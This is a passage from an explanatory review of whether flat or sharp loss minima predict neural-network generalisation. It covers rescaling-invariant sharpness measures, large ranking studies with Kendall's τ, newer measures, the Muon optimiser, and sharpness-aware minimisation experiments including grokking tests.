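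This rise in loss approximates the gap between training and test loss if the neighbourhoods of the training examples represent the data well and the correct label stays the same within each neighbourhood. Petzka and colleagues tested the label condition on synthetic two-class data, drawing 100 datasets of 500 points at each of several distances between the classes. The correlation between relative flatness and the generalisation gap weakened and finally disappeared as labels became less locally constant.

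They also trained 110 versions of LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, varying the initial weights, learning rate, batch size and optimiser. Relative flatness correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap than the trace of the Hessian, the size of the weights or a PAC-Bayes measure did. The Fisher–Rao norm, which is also unaffected by rescaling, had the weakest correlation, so a measure that is unaffected by rescaling is not necessarily a good predictor of the gap.

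The measure applies to one layer at a time. Rescaling whole layers does not change it, but rescaling single units can, unless one first standardises the features by their variance.

### Symmetries beyond rescaling

Other changes of weights besides rescaling also preserve a network's outputs. Attention layers in a Transformer depend on the product of two weight matrices, so multiplying the first by any invertible matrix leaves the outputs unchanged if the second is adjusted to cancel it. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites work arguing that a meaningful sharpness measure for Transformers must remove these richer symmetries as well.

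Adaptive sharpness can differ between weights that compute the same function, even when ordinary λmax does not. Suppose that a network multiplies its input by u₁v₁ + u₂v₂, and that the training example again has input 1 and target 1. Setting u and v both to (1, 0) gives the same function as setting both to (0.71, 0.71), which rotates each vector by 45 degrees. Ordinary λmax is 2 in both cases, but the eigenvalue that determines adaptive sharpness is 2 in the first and 1 in the second.

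A more general approach treats all weight settings connected by a symmetry as a single point and measures curvature on the resulting smaller space. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) does this for squared-error loss, using the trace of the Hessian. If SGD with batch size B is stable on the smaller space near a minimum that fits every example, the trace there is at most 2B/η. Under further assumptions about the network and the data, this limit implies a bound on the sensitivity of outputs to inputs, and then a bound on test error. Miyagawa tested the limit on the trace using a ReLU network with ten hidden units and 25 training examples. Of 27 combinations of learning rate and batch size, 11 were stable, and all 11 satisfied the limit. But the theorem applies to SGD steps taken on the smaller space, while ordinary SGD updates the original weights, and its stability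 still depends on their scale.

Curvature in the smaller space also depends on how distance is measured. In the two-weight example, the only quantity left is the product p = ab, and the loss (p − 1)²/2 has a curvature of 1 at the minimum. In terms of q = p³, the curvature at the same minimum is 1/9. Dinh and colleagues make the same point about smooth changes of coordinates in general. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) cites Kristiadi and colleagues, who showed that curvature does not depend on the coordinates if one specifies the measure of distance and converts it along with them. The curvature still depends on the measure chosen, and invariance alone does not determine which measure tracks test error.

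### The scale of the outputs

Squared-error targets fix the size of a network's outputs, but with cross-entropy the outputs can keep growing after the network has fitted the data, which lowers both λmax and adaptive sharpness. Suppose a classifier has one weight w and gives the correct class of each training example a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−w). The curvature of the loss is p(1 − p), and the adaptive sharpness is w²p(1 − p). The last column of the table gives the loss on a test example that the classifier gets wrong with the same confidence.

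| w | Curvature | Adaptive curvature | Loss on a misclassified example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.420 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.166 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0045 | 10.0 |

Raising w from 2 to 10 changes none of the classifier's decisions. It lowers the curvature by a factor of about 2,300 and the adaptive curvature by a factor of about 90, but makes the loss on each mistake nearly five times as large. The overconfident classifier is the flattest by both measures.

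Granziol found this pattern in real training. He trained a classifier without hidden layers on MNIST with weight decay of 0, 0.0001 and 0.0005. Validation accuracy rose from 93.48% to 94.00% and 94.08%, and λmax rose from 12.3 to 14.2 and 15.8. The loss of such a classifier is convex, so its surface has no separate valleys where training could end. Weight decay made the minimum sharper by keeping the weights small. In a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, weight decay raised accuracy from 94.4% to 96.7% and again increased sharpness.

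Some studies therefore divide each example's outputs by their standard deviation across the classes before measuring sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues take this method from Tsuzuku and colleagues (2020). In the one-weight classifier, the division turns the two outputs, w/2 and −w/2, into 1 and −1 for every positive w. The three classifiers in the table then have the same sharpness. Their accuracy is also the same, but their test losses differ, so normalised sharpness cannot explain differences in test loss that come from confidence alone.

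### Sharp minima from larger training sets

Rescaling a network's weights in this way leaves the function it computes unchanged, but sharp minima can also generalise well when they compute a different function from the flat ones. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks in which both sharp and flat models generalise perfectly. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) produced sharp minima that generalise well from standard image data by changing only the number of training examples.

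Fan and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST of different sizes and measured the flatness of all of them on the training loss of a small subset. A network trained on all 60,000 images also fits any 60 of them, so it is a minimum on the 60-image loss surface too. The researchers moved the weights in 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the network's filters to limit the effect of rescaling. They recorded how far the weights could move before the loss reached 0.1, and used these distances to estimate the volume of the low-loss region.

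On the 60-image surface, the network trained on those 60 images had the largest region. Networks trained on more data had smaller regions but much better test accuracy, which was 97.7% with all the images and 67.5% with 60. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 reached 75.5% when trained on the full dataset and 23.0% when trained on a thousandth of it. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average and shortest distances gave the same ranking as the volume.

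Fan and colleagues explain this by supposing that gradient descent tends to end in regions of large volume. With 60 images, the largest regions belong to networks that generalise poorly. Adding images raises the loss in those regions, so a smaller region that already existed becomes the largest one left. Adding images with wrong labels also made training end in smaller regions, even when the added images amounted to only about 3% of the original set, and those networks generalised worse. Most sharp minima therefore seem to generalise poorly, and training reaches the good ones only when it has more correctly labelled data.

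The result contradicts the claim that a flatter minimum on a given loss surface always generalises better. It is weaker evidence about networks trained on the same data, because the better networks were trained with labels that the 60-image loss does not include. When Fan and colleagues kept the dataset fixed and used smaller batches or sharpness-aware minimisation, larger volumes went with higher test accuracy. The volume also depends on how far below 0.1 the loss starts, so a network that fits the 60 images more closely tends to have a larger one.

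Fan and colleagues found a counterexample in modular arithmetic with a fixed training set. When they extended training from 500 to 5,000 epochs, the training loss hardly changed, but the volume shrank steadily and test accuracy rose sharply. They cite earlier evidence that the final networks in such tasks use a simple rule based on the problem's cyclic structure. Such a network can have a short description even though small changes to its weights spoil it, which breaks the link between flatness and simplicity that the description-length argument relies on.

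## Ranking many trained networks by sharpness

Researchers test how well sharpness, with or without a correction for rescaling, predicts test error. They train many networks with different settings, rank them by sharpness and by test error, and measure how well the two rankings agree.

### Kendall's τ on four networks

Kendall's τ is the usual measure of how well the ranking by sharpness agrees with the ranking by test error. It is the number of pairs of networks in which the sharper one has the higher test error, minus the number in which the sharper one has the lower test error, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, a τ of 0.4 means that sharpness orders 70% of the pairs correctly.

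| Network | Learning rate | Sharpness | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 180 | 8.0 |
| B | 0.01 | 160 | 8.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 19 | 6.1 |
| D | 0.1 | 17 | 6.5 |

These four invented networks form six pairs. Both networks with the smaller learning rate are sharper and have higher test error than both networks with the larger one, so sharpness ranks those four pairs correctly. It ranks A–B and C–D incorrectly, which gives τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Among networks with the same learning rate, τ is −1. A positive τ can therefore arise because the learning rate affects both sharpness and test error, even if flatness does not help.

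### Ten thousand networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the first large study of this kind in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They chose three values for each of seven settings: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay, optimiser and dropout (the share of units that training switches off at random). They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. Repeats and a second dataset, photographs of house numbers, brought the total above 10,000 networks. They stopped training when the cross-entropy reached 0.01, because otherwise differences in the final training loss could help to predict test results. They then compared 40 measures with the generalisation gap, here the test error minus the training error.

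To limit the problem in the four-network example, they also computed τ within groups of three networks that differed in a single setting. They averaged these values for each setting and then over the seven settings, and called the result Ψ. A measure that ranked networks perfectly by depth and otherwise at random would have a τ of 0.36 but a Ψ of 0.11.

| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, perturbations scaled to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 |
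| Worst-case sharpness, combined with the size of the weights | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average-case (PAC-Bayes) sharpness, combined with the size of the weights | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Path norm (size of the weight products along paths through the network) | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Bound based on the layers' spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.43 |

The measure in the top row is the inverse of the largest perturbation that keeps training error at or below 10%. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues also ranked the networks by their true generalisation gap plus noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points. This ranking had a τ of 0.71 and a Ψ of 0.49, so when only one setting changed, sharpness ranked the networks about as well as the noisy gap did.

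One could predict much of that success from the settings alone. Among networks that differed only in learning rate, the best sharpness measure had an average τ of 0.76, while assuming that a larger learning rate generalises better gave 0.73. For weight decay, both methods gave 0.74. For dropout, sharpness gave 0.15 and the setting alone gave 0.97. But sharpness combines the effects of several settings in one number, which no single setting can do.

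Jiang and colleagues also tested how well sharpness helps predict the gap when up to two of the settings are already known. In the worst case, sharpness removed about 5% of the uncertainty about which of two networks had the larger gap, compared with 3.6% for the spectral bound. They described their methods as only a small step towards establishing causes.

### Failures that an average hides

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, proposed judging each measure by its worst case. If a measure always ranks networks correctly in 95 kinds of comparison and always wrongly in the other five, its average error is only 5%. They argued that such a measure has still failed as a theory, because a theory should hold across all the settings it claims to cover.

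They trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and the house-number photographs and tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs. Each comparison was between two configurations that differed in one respect, such as three layers against four, with ten random seeds for each. They dropped pairs whose generalisation gaps differed by less than the noise between runs. Each of the 24 measures put all the pairs in the wrong order in at least one comparison.

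Most measures predicted the effect of a larger training set, but none was reliable for width. Since all the networks had far more weights than they needed, width barely changed the generalisation gap, and only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons remained after the noise filter. A PAC-Bayes flatness measure did well when depth rose from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five, with nearly all its failures on CIFAR-10. When the learning rate changed, measures based on the size of the weights did better than the others, including the sharpness measures.

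The worst-case standard is strict, since a measure fails if it does badly in a single comparison, even if it works in most of the others. Some of the comparisons also go beyond what the flat-minima hypothesis claims. The hypothesis is about minima on the same loss surface, but networks of different depth or width have different weight spaces. A fairer test would hold the architecture and the training data fixed.

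### Transformers on larger datasets

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran that test in 2023, mostly on Transformers, using adaptive sharpness so that rescaling could not distort the results. They distinguished two hypotheses. The strong one is that sharpness correlates highly with test error, which would suggest a causal link. The weak one is that the flattest networks generalise well, although some sharp networks may too.

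Their main measure was the worst rise in loss when each weight can move by at most a fraction ρ of its own size, averaged over batches of 256 training examples. They computed it with and without normalising the outputs, the correction for overconfident networks. They applied it to five existing or new collections of networks and, in addition, to Transformers pre-trained on a larger image collection:

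- 56 vision Transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with different data augmentation, weight decay and dropout, and test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%
- 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, made up of the original and 71 copies fine-tuned on ImageNet with random settings
- 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another (the MNLI dataset), which differed only in their random seed
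- 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision Transformers trained on CIFAR-10, of which they kept those with at most 1% training error

The table gives τ between worst-case adaptive sharpness and test error. For the first three rows, the shifted data are photographs chosen to be hard for image classifiers (ImageNet-A). For BERT they are sentence pairs on which a word-overlap shortcut fails, and for CIFAR-10 they are corrupted images.

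| Networks | Same distribution, normalised | Same distribution, unnormalised | Shifted data, normalised | Shifted data, unnormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet Transformers, from scratch | 0.08 | −0.42 | −0.07 | −0.41 |
| ImageNet Transformers, pre-trained | −0.48 | −0.10 | −0.51 | −0.07 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.41 | −0.58 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.09 | −0.24 |
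| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | −0.36 | 0.18 | −0.42 |
| Transformers, CIFAR-10 | −0.20 | −0.68 | −0.23 | −0.63 |

The flat-minima hypothesis predicts that all 24 values will be positive, but only four are above 0.05. The weak hypothesis is no better supported. Among the ImageNet Transformers trained from scratch, the networks that were flattest by the unnormalised measure tended to have the largest test errors.

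One measure, average-case adaptive sharpness with normalised outputs, looked more promising. It had a τ of 0.46 on the networks trained from scratch, and between 0.31 and 0.44 on five shifted or newly collected test sets. At the same radius, it had a τ of −0.11 on the pre-trained networks, so the correlation did not carry over even to networks of the same general kind on the same task.

The CIFAR-10 runs tested three possible explanations for the poor results on ImageNet, namely that Transformers behave unusually, that ImageNet is too large, and that the ImageNet networks had stopped too far from a minimum. Sharpness still predicted test error poorly for both architectures, even on the small dataset and with training error near zero. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, sharpness correlated strongly with test error, but the correlation did not hold between augmentation groups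 because augmentation changed test error in ways that sharpness did not reflect. For the Transformers, the correlation was weak even within groups, and networks whose sharpness differed tenfold could have the same test error.

### Sharpness and the learning rate

Sharpness was much more consistently related to the learning rate. In both sets of CIFAR-10 networks, those trained with larger learning rates tended to have lower adaptive sharpness, especially among networks with the same augmentation. This extends the link between η and λmax to a measure that rescaling does not change.

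The sign of the correlation between sharpness and test error then depends on whether a large learning rate helps. It often does for ResNets trained from scratch, so flatter networks tend to have lower test error. In the fine-tuned CLIP models that Andriushchenko and colleagues examined, larger learning rates again went with lower sharpness, but with higher error on shifted data. The flatter models did worse because large steps had moved them further from CLIP's pretrained weights, destroying robust features learned from a dataset far larger than ImageNet.

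The BERT models are a useful control because they all had the same learning rate and other settings. Their errors on MNLI were too similar for a ranking to mean much. On the word-overlap test, their errors ranged from 45% to 95%, but worst-case sharpness still did not predict them. Average-case sharpness had a τ of −0.58 on this test, with sharper models tending to do better.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also note that batch size, momentum and weight decay affect the amount of noise in SGD, as the learning rate does. A study that varies all four may therefore appear to provide four separate confirmations of the hypothesis when its results reflect a single trend.

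A small model illustrates why a single definition of sharpness may not suffice. Let a network multiply each input xᵢ by uᵢvᵢ and add up the results, and write βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. With simplified inputs and a suitable adaptive scaling, average-case sharpness at a minimum is proportional to the sum of the |βᵢ|, and worst-case sharpness to the largest |βᵢ|. The solution β = (1, 0, 0, 0) is therefore flatter than β = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) by the average-case measure, since the sums are 1 and 2, but sharper by the worst-case measure, since the largest entries are 1 and 0.5. The first kind of solution is more likely to generalise if only a few inputs matter, and the second if all of them matter equally. Across 200 such networks with 200 inputs, 90% of them irrelevant, average-case sharpness reached a τ of about 0.8 with test loss, but choosing that measure required knowing that most inputs were irrelevant.

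### New measures since 2025

These failures have prompted new measures. A new measure may correlate highly with generalisation because it predicts how unseen networks will rank, or because it has enough adjustable choices to fit the networks on which its inventors tested it. Changing the radius alone can reverse the sign of the correlation. For the CIFAR-10 ResNets, the τ of one adaptive measure with normalised outputs went from 0.19 at a radius of 0.25 to −0.52 at a radius of 2.

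**Rényi sharpness.** Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, argue that generalisation depends on how unevenly curvature is spread over directions. They divide the eigenvalues of one layer's Hessian by their sum, which gives positive fractions pᵢ that add up to 1, and compute the Rényi entropy

H_α = log(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

where α is a positive number other than 1. Rényi sharpness is −H_α. With α = 2, a Hessian with one eigenvalue of 100 and 999 of 0.01 scores −0.19, and one with a thousand eigenvalues of 1 scores −6.9, so the even spectrum counts as flatter. Rescaling a layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same factor and leaves the score unchanged. The same property means that a layer with a thousand eigenvalues of 10,000 also scores −6.9, although a given shift in its weights raises the loss 10,000 times as much. Rényi sharpness thus discards the overall level of curvature,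 which is what the learning rate limits.

Zhang and colleagues report a strong and consistent correlation with generalisation and prove two bounds on test loss, but the bounds cannot explain the correlation. In one bound, −H_α/2 appears inside a square root, divided by about twice the number of training examples. H_α cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of weights in the layer, so with a million weights and 50,000 examples, the entropy can change the bound by at most 0.008, far less than typical differences between networks. The other bound divides the entropy by the number of weights, so its effect is even smaller. The evidence for the measure is therefore empirical, and it depends on fixing α and the layer before looking at the test results.

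PAC-Bayes bounds pair sharpness with the size of the weights, which is one measure of complexity. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept sharpness and complexity as separate numbers instead of merging them by a formula. They combined four sharpness measures with four complexity measures and counted the pairs of networks in which one network was lower on both. The contradiction rate is the share of those pairs in which the network lower on both had the larger gap between test and training loss. Guessing would give a rate of about 50%.

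For a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, ordinary adaptive sharpness paired with the size of the weights had a contradiction rate of 49.5%. Measuring sharpness with much larger perturbations, with a standard deviation half the size of each weight, cut the rate to 3.4%. Also replacing the size of the weights with the size of the network's outputs on reference data cut it further, to 1.5%. This last combination had a rate of 2.1% when Cheng and colleagues pooled four architectures, and 6.6% when they also pooled optimisers. For a WideResNet without batch normalisation, its rate was 31.3%, and none of the sixteen combinations worked well.

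A contradiction rate involves no fitted constants, so the low rates on pooled networks are better evidence of predictive power than a good fit would be. The study also reports R², the share of variation in the gap that a straight-line formula explains, with values up to 0.98. The formula was fitted to the same networks, so these values only show how well it fits them. The contradiction rates also look better than they should because the best of sixteen combinations was chosen after seeing the results.

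The result says little about flat minima for two reasons. First, perturbations half the size of a weight reach far beyond the local curvature that η controls. Second, the outcome is a gap in loss, which grows when a network becomes more confident in its mistakes. Output size partly measures confidence, so it can correctly rank networks by loss gap even when their accuracy is equal.

**Sharpness dimension.** At the edge of stability, the weights may keep moving within a region instead of settling at a point. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) bounds the largest generalisation gap in that region by a measure of the region's dimension. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies a small displacement along an eigenvector of the loss Hessian with eigenvalue h by |1 − ηh|. The sharpness dimension is the number of logarithms of these factors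 that can be added, from largest to smallest, before the total turns negative, plus a fraction for the next one.

Suppose η = 0.01 and a Hessian has one eigenvalue of 220 and a thousand of 0.1. The first direction stretches by a factor of 1.2 (logarithm 0.182), and each of the others shrinks by a factor of 0.999 (logarithm −0.001). Cancelling the stretch takes 182 shrinking directions, so the dimension is about 183. If the thousand small eigenvalues are 1 instead, the dimension is about 19. The network that is flatter in most directions has the higher dimension and the weaker guarantee, so the measure can contradict the flat-minima hypothesis despite its name.

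Tuci and colleagues tested the sharpness dimension on grids of learning rates and batch sizes. On a three-layer MNIST network small enough for an exact Hessian, it correlated with the gap better than any alternative they tried, while the largest stretching factor had a weak negative correlation. On a larger MNIST network, the sharpness dimension had the highest τ, but a measure based on the path of training did slightly better on average within groups that varied one setting. They also trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on a small collection of Wikipedia text. Ordinary sharpness had a strong negative correlation with the gap in loss when they used the AdamW optimiser, while the sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlation across optimisers.

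The definition has no constant to tune, and the same formula worked on MNIST and GPT-2, which is evidence that the dimension predicts generalisation. But the formula includes the learning rate η, which was one of the settings that varied between networks. Showing that the dimension adds something would require comparing its ranking with one based on learning rate and batch size alone.

### The Muon optimiser

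Muon, an optimiser from 2024, makes the singular values of each layer's accumulated gradient matrix nearly equal, so that a few strong directions do not dominate the step. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) asked whether the flat-minima hypothesis holds for networks trained with Muon. They tuned SGD, Adam and two versions of Muon for accuracy on CIFAR-10 and compared 64 runs of a VGG-like network for each optimiser.

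At a fixed learning rate, sharper networks tended to have larger gaps in accuracy for each optimiser. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was 0.27 to 0.49 for λmax and 0.45 to 0.69 for adaptive sharpness. Čović and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis holds about as well for Muon as for SGD and Adam.

That conclusion depends on the learning-rate schedule. The correlation disappeared when the learning rate decayed linearly to the end of training, as it usually does in practice. At a fixed rate, SGD reached only 87% training accuracy, and its validation accuracy varied by almost six points between runs, which suggests that the weights were still fluctuating when training stopped. Away from a minimum, worst-case sharpness mostly reflects the size of the gradient, so a run that stopped at a bad moment could score badly on both sharpness and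 validation accuracy even if its valley was no different from those of other runs.

Nor did sharpness explain the differences between optimisers:

| Schedule | Optimiser | Validation accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Adaptive sharpness (× 10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Muon (normalised) | 90 | 7 | 0.82 |
| Fixed | SGD | 80 | 7 | 2.06 |
| Fixed | Adam | 87 | 4 | 1.93 |
| Decaying | Muon (normalised) | 94 | 6 | 0.71 |
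| Decaying | SGD | 92 | 6 | 0.32 |
| Decaying | Adam | 92 | 7 | 0.56 |

With a fixed learning rate, Muon found flatter solutions than Adam but had a larger generalisation gap. With a decaying learning rate, Muon found the sharpest and most accurate solutions of the three optimisers.

Muon also departs from the usual stability limit. In full-batch runs on a small tanh network, Čović and colleagues found that Muon stayed above its sharpness threshold without diverging, while Adam and RMSprop, a related optimiser, stayed near theirs. They measured the sharpness of the Hessian after adjusting it for the way Muon rescales the gradient. They suspect, but did not test, that Muon's steps line up poorly with the sharpest directions, so the largest eigenvalue overstates how unstable training is.

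## Training that penalises curvature directly

Researchers can build a preference for flat regions into training and see whether the networks improve, instead of comparing finished networks. The best-known method for this is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020.

### How SAM works

Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights w. SAM tries to lower the highest loss within a distance ρ of them:

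minimise over w: max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε)

Foret and colleagues motivate this objective with a PAC-Bayes bound, which says that the test loss is at most the worst nearby training loss plus a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ². Wen, Ma and Li (2022) point out in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* that the proof uses the average loss over random perturbations, which cannot exceed the worst loss. The theory therefore gives a better reason to penalise the average loss than the worst loss.

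Finding the exact worst point would take a search at every training step. SAM treats the loss near w as a sloping plane instead, so that the highest point within reach lies straight uphill:

ε̂ = ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

w_new = w − η ∇L(w + ε̂)

Each step computes the gradient at w, moves uphill by ρ, computes a second gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This roughly doubles the computation needed for training. The exact derivative of L(w + ε̂) also has a term involving the Hessian, because ε̂ depends on w. SAM drops this term as a second approximation.

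Foret and colleagues tested both approximations on wide convolutional networks. When they restored the dropped term, test error on CIFAR-10 went up. When they replaced the single uphill step with five, the search found nearby points with much higher loss, and the estimated rise in loss at the end of training went from 0.17 to 2.26. Test error on CIFAR-10 was 2.77% with either one step or five, and on CIFAR-100 it fell only from 16.72% to 16.60%. Following the stated objective more closely made little difference to accuracy, so the objective may not fully explain why SAM works.

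### Accuracy gains

Foret and colleagues replaced the usual optimiser with SAM in networks others had already tuned heavily. Because SAM needs more computation, they let the CIFAR networks without it train for up to twice as many epochs and kept the better result. The ImageNet results for networks trained from scratch are the best of three training lengths.

| Network and data | Test error without SAM (%) | Test error with SAM (%) |
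|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 18.8 | 16.5 |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100 | 19.7 | 14.6 |
| PyramidNet with strong regularisation and augmentation, CIFAR-100 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22.3 | 20.9 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 20.3 | 18.4 |
| EfficientNet-L2, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 11.8 | 11.4 |

SAM helped in every comparison, but least when the network was already strongly regularised. It helped most when training labels were wrong. When 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were randomly changed, a ResNet-32 reached 26.2% accuracy on clean test images with SGD and 77.9% with SAM.

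The gains have held up in later work. In *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Deng and Pang (2026) trained three networks on CIFAR-100 and found that SAM raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.7 points.

SAM also lowers curvature. Foret and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and measured a λmax of about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, Deng and Pang measured 291 with SGD and 167 with SAM. Neither experiment shows that lower curvature caused the better accuracy. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* reports that SAM still lowers λmax at large batch sizes where its accuracy gain disappears.

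The 2020 experiments by Foret and colleagues suggest that curvature over the whole training set is the wrong quantity to look at. In practice, SAM computes the perturbation from a small group of m examples. Smaller groups gave better test accuracy, and sharpness measured over these groups predicted the generalisation gap better as m fell.

### Why the uphill step does not target λmax

The steepest direction at a point is not always the most curved one. For the loss L = (100x² + y²)/2 at the point x = 0, y = 1, the largest curvature is 100, in the x direction, but the gradient points along y. With ρ = 0.1, SAM moves to y = 1.1 and the loss rises by 0.105. A move of the same length along x would raise it by 0.5. At this point SAM responds only to the curvature of 1 along y.

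Luo, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, expanded the SAM step to third order in the derivatives of the loss. On average, SAM with small steps approximately follows the downhill direction of

L + ρ E[‖g‖] + (ρ²/2) E[gᵀH_b g / ‖g‖²]

where g and H_b are the gradient and Hessian on a random batch. In differentiating the last term, one holds the direction of g fixed. The middle term penalises large gradients and does not measure curvature. The last term measures curvature along the batch gradient, much as Batch Sharpness does, and equals a penalty on λmax only if that gradient lies along the top eigenvector of the batch's Hessian. At ρ = 0.05, which Foret and colleagues recommend as a default, the weights on the two terms are 0.05 and 0.00125.

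Luo and colleagues found that the batch gradient was often poorly aligned with the top eigenvector in real training, which weakens SAM's effect on λmax. Their method, Eigen-SAM, estimates the eigenvector from time to time and adds it to the perturbation. *X-SAM* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It reports that SAM tends towards sharp regions when the angle between the gradient and the top eigenvector is less than 90 degrees, and it shrinks the gradient's component along that eigenvector. An eigenvector has no preferred sign, so the 90-degree rule needs a convention for choosing the sign.

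Close to a minimum, the alignment can arise without help. On a quadratic loss with full batches, SAM acts along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ as if the curvature were

λ + ρλ²/‖∇L‖

The extra term grows without limit as the gradient shrinks, so the weights never settle. They keep bouncing across the valley, mostly in its sharpest direction, and the gradient aligns with that direction. Wen, Ma and Li prove that full-batch SAM then lowers λmax, provided that ρ and η are very small and the minima form a connected surface. With a batch size of 1, SAM instead lowers the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. This is because, in a network with one output, each example that the network fits exactly has curvature in only one direction, so lowering every example's largest eigenvalue lowers the trace. For batch sizes in between, the gradient may not align this way.

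The same analysis explains why it matters that SAM drops the term for how its perturbation depends on the weights. Keeping the term, and so exactly minimising the loss after one uphill step, would favour minima whose smallest nonzero eigenvalue is low, because training could then align the gradient with the flattest direction. In 2023, Wen, Li and Ma went on to argue that lower sharpness cannot account for all of SAM's benefit.

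### A bound on the curvature that SAM tolerates

Since SAM exaggerates curvature near a minimum, it should become unstable at minima where SGD would stay. Deng and Pang derived a limit for mini-batch SAM:

λmax ≤ ∛(bΓ / (2ρη²))

Here b is the batch size and Γ is an upper limit on the average size of the gradient.

The derivation starts from a minimum that fits every example, where the loss is roughly quadratic. The mini-batch noise in a SAM step is proportional to the current loss L, and one part of it has covariance 4ρL·H²/(b‖∇L‖). A step of size η with this noise adds 2ρη²L·tr(H³)/(b‖∇L‖) to the expected loss. If this is more than L, the loss grows at every step. Stability therefore requires tr(H³) to be at most b‖∇L‖/(2ρη²). The same bound applies to λmax³, which cannot exceed tr(H³).

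Doubling ρ or halving the batch size lowers the limit by 21%, and doubling η lowers it by 37%. With b = 128, η = 0.1, ρ = 0.1 and Γ = 1, the limit is 40, twice the full-batch threshold 2/η = 20. It drops below 20 only if Γ is below 0.125, so the formula is more useful for predicting trends than λmax itself. The proof also assumes squared-error loss, a linearised network, and a full-batch gradient that is tiny compared with those of single examples.

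Deng and Pang tested the trend by training 450 ResNet-18s and 450 VGG-19s on CIFAR-100, using every combination of five batch sizes, five learning rates and 18 values of ρ. They then calculated the rank correlation between ρ and λmax at each fixed batch size and learning rate. All 50 correlations were negative and 49 were statistically significant, so larger radii reliably led to lower curvature.

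The results for accuracy fit the flat-minima hypothesis badly. Across all settings, the correlation between ∛(b/(2ρη²)) and the best test accuracy was 0.91 for both architectures. A larger value of this quantity allows more curvature, so settings with a looser limit tended to be more accurate. Deng and Pang report the positive association but do not discuss how it fits the idea that flatter minima generalise better. Very large values of ρ and η can harm training for other reasons, which may explain the positive correlation, but the correlation is not evidence that a tighter limit on curvature improves accuracy.

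### Flat networks that only memorise

If flatness caused generalisation, making a network flatter should help it generalise even when it has only memorised its training data. Harwani (2026) tested this in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* using grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it generalises.

Harwani trained Transformers with one or two layers to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by p, where p was 97 or 113. He used 30% of the possible pairs for training and the other 70% for validation. Every run used full batches, the AdamW optimiser and a learning rate of 0.001. Harwani tested SAM alone, weight decay alone, both, and neither, with nine values of ρ from 0.01 to 1.25 and five random seeds per setting. A run counted as generalising once its training and validation accuracy both exceeded 99%.

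Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% generalised. None of the 200 runs without weight decay did, including the 180 that used SAM. The table shows the one-layer networks for p = 113. Relative flatness is Petzka and colleagues' measure, calculated for the final layer, and lower values mean a flatter network.

| Training | Runs that generalised | Validation accuracy (%) | λmax | Relative flatness |
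|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 of 5 | 31 | 0.0021 | 48 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 0 of 5 | 42 | 0.00003 | 0.28 |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 100 | 0.055 | 9.2 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.5, and weight decay | 5 of 5 | 100 | 1.3 | 1,560 |

Training with SAM alone made the network about 70 times flatter than training without regularisation, but the network still got most validation pairs wrong. The most sharply curved network in the table generalised perfectly. These results are strong evidence that flatness is not sufficient for generalisation on this task.

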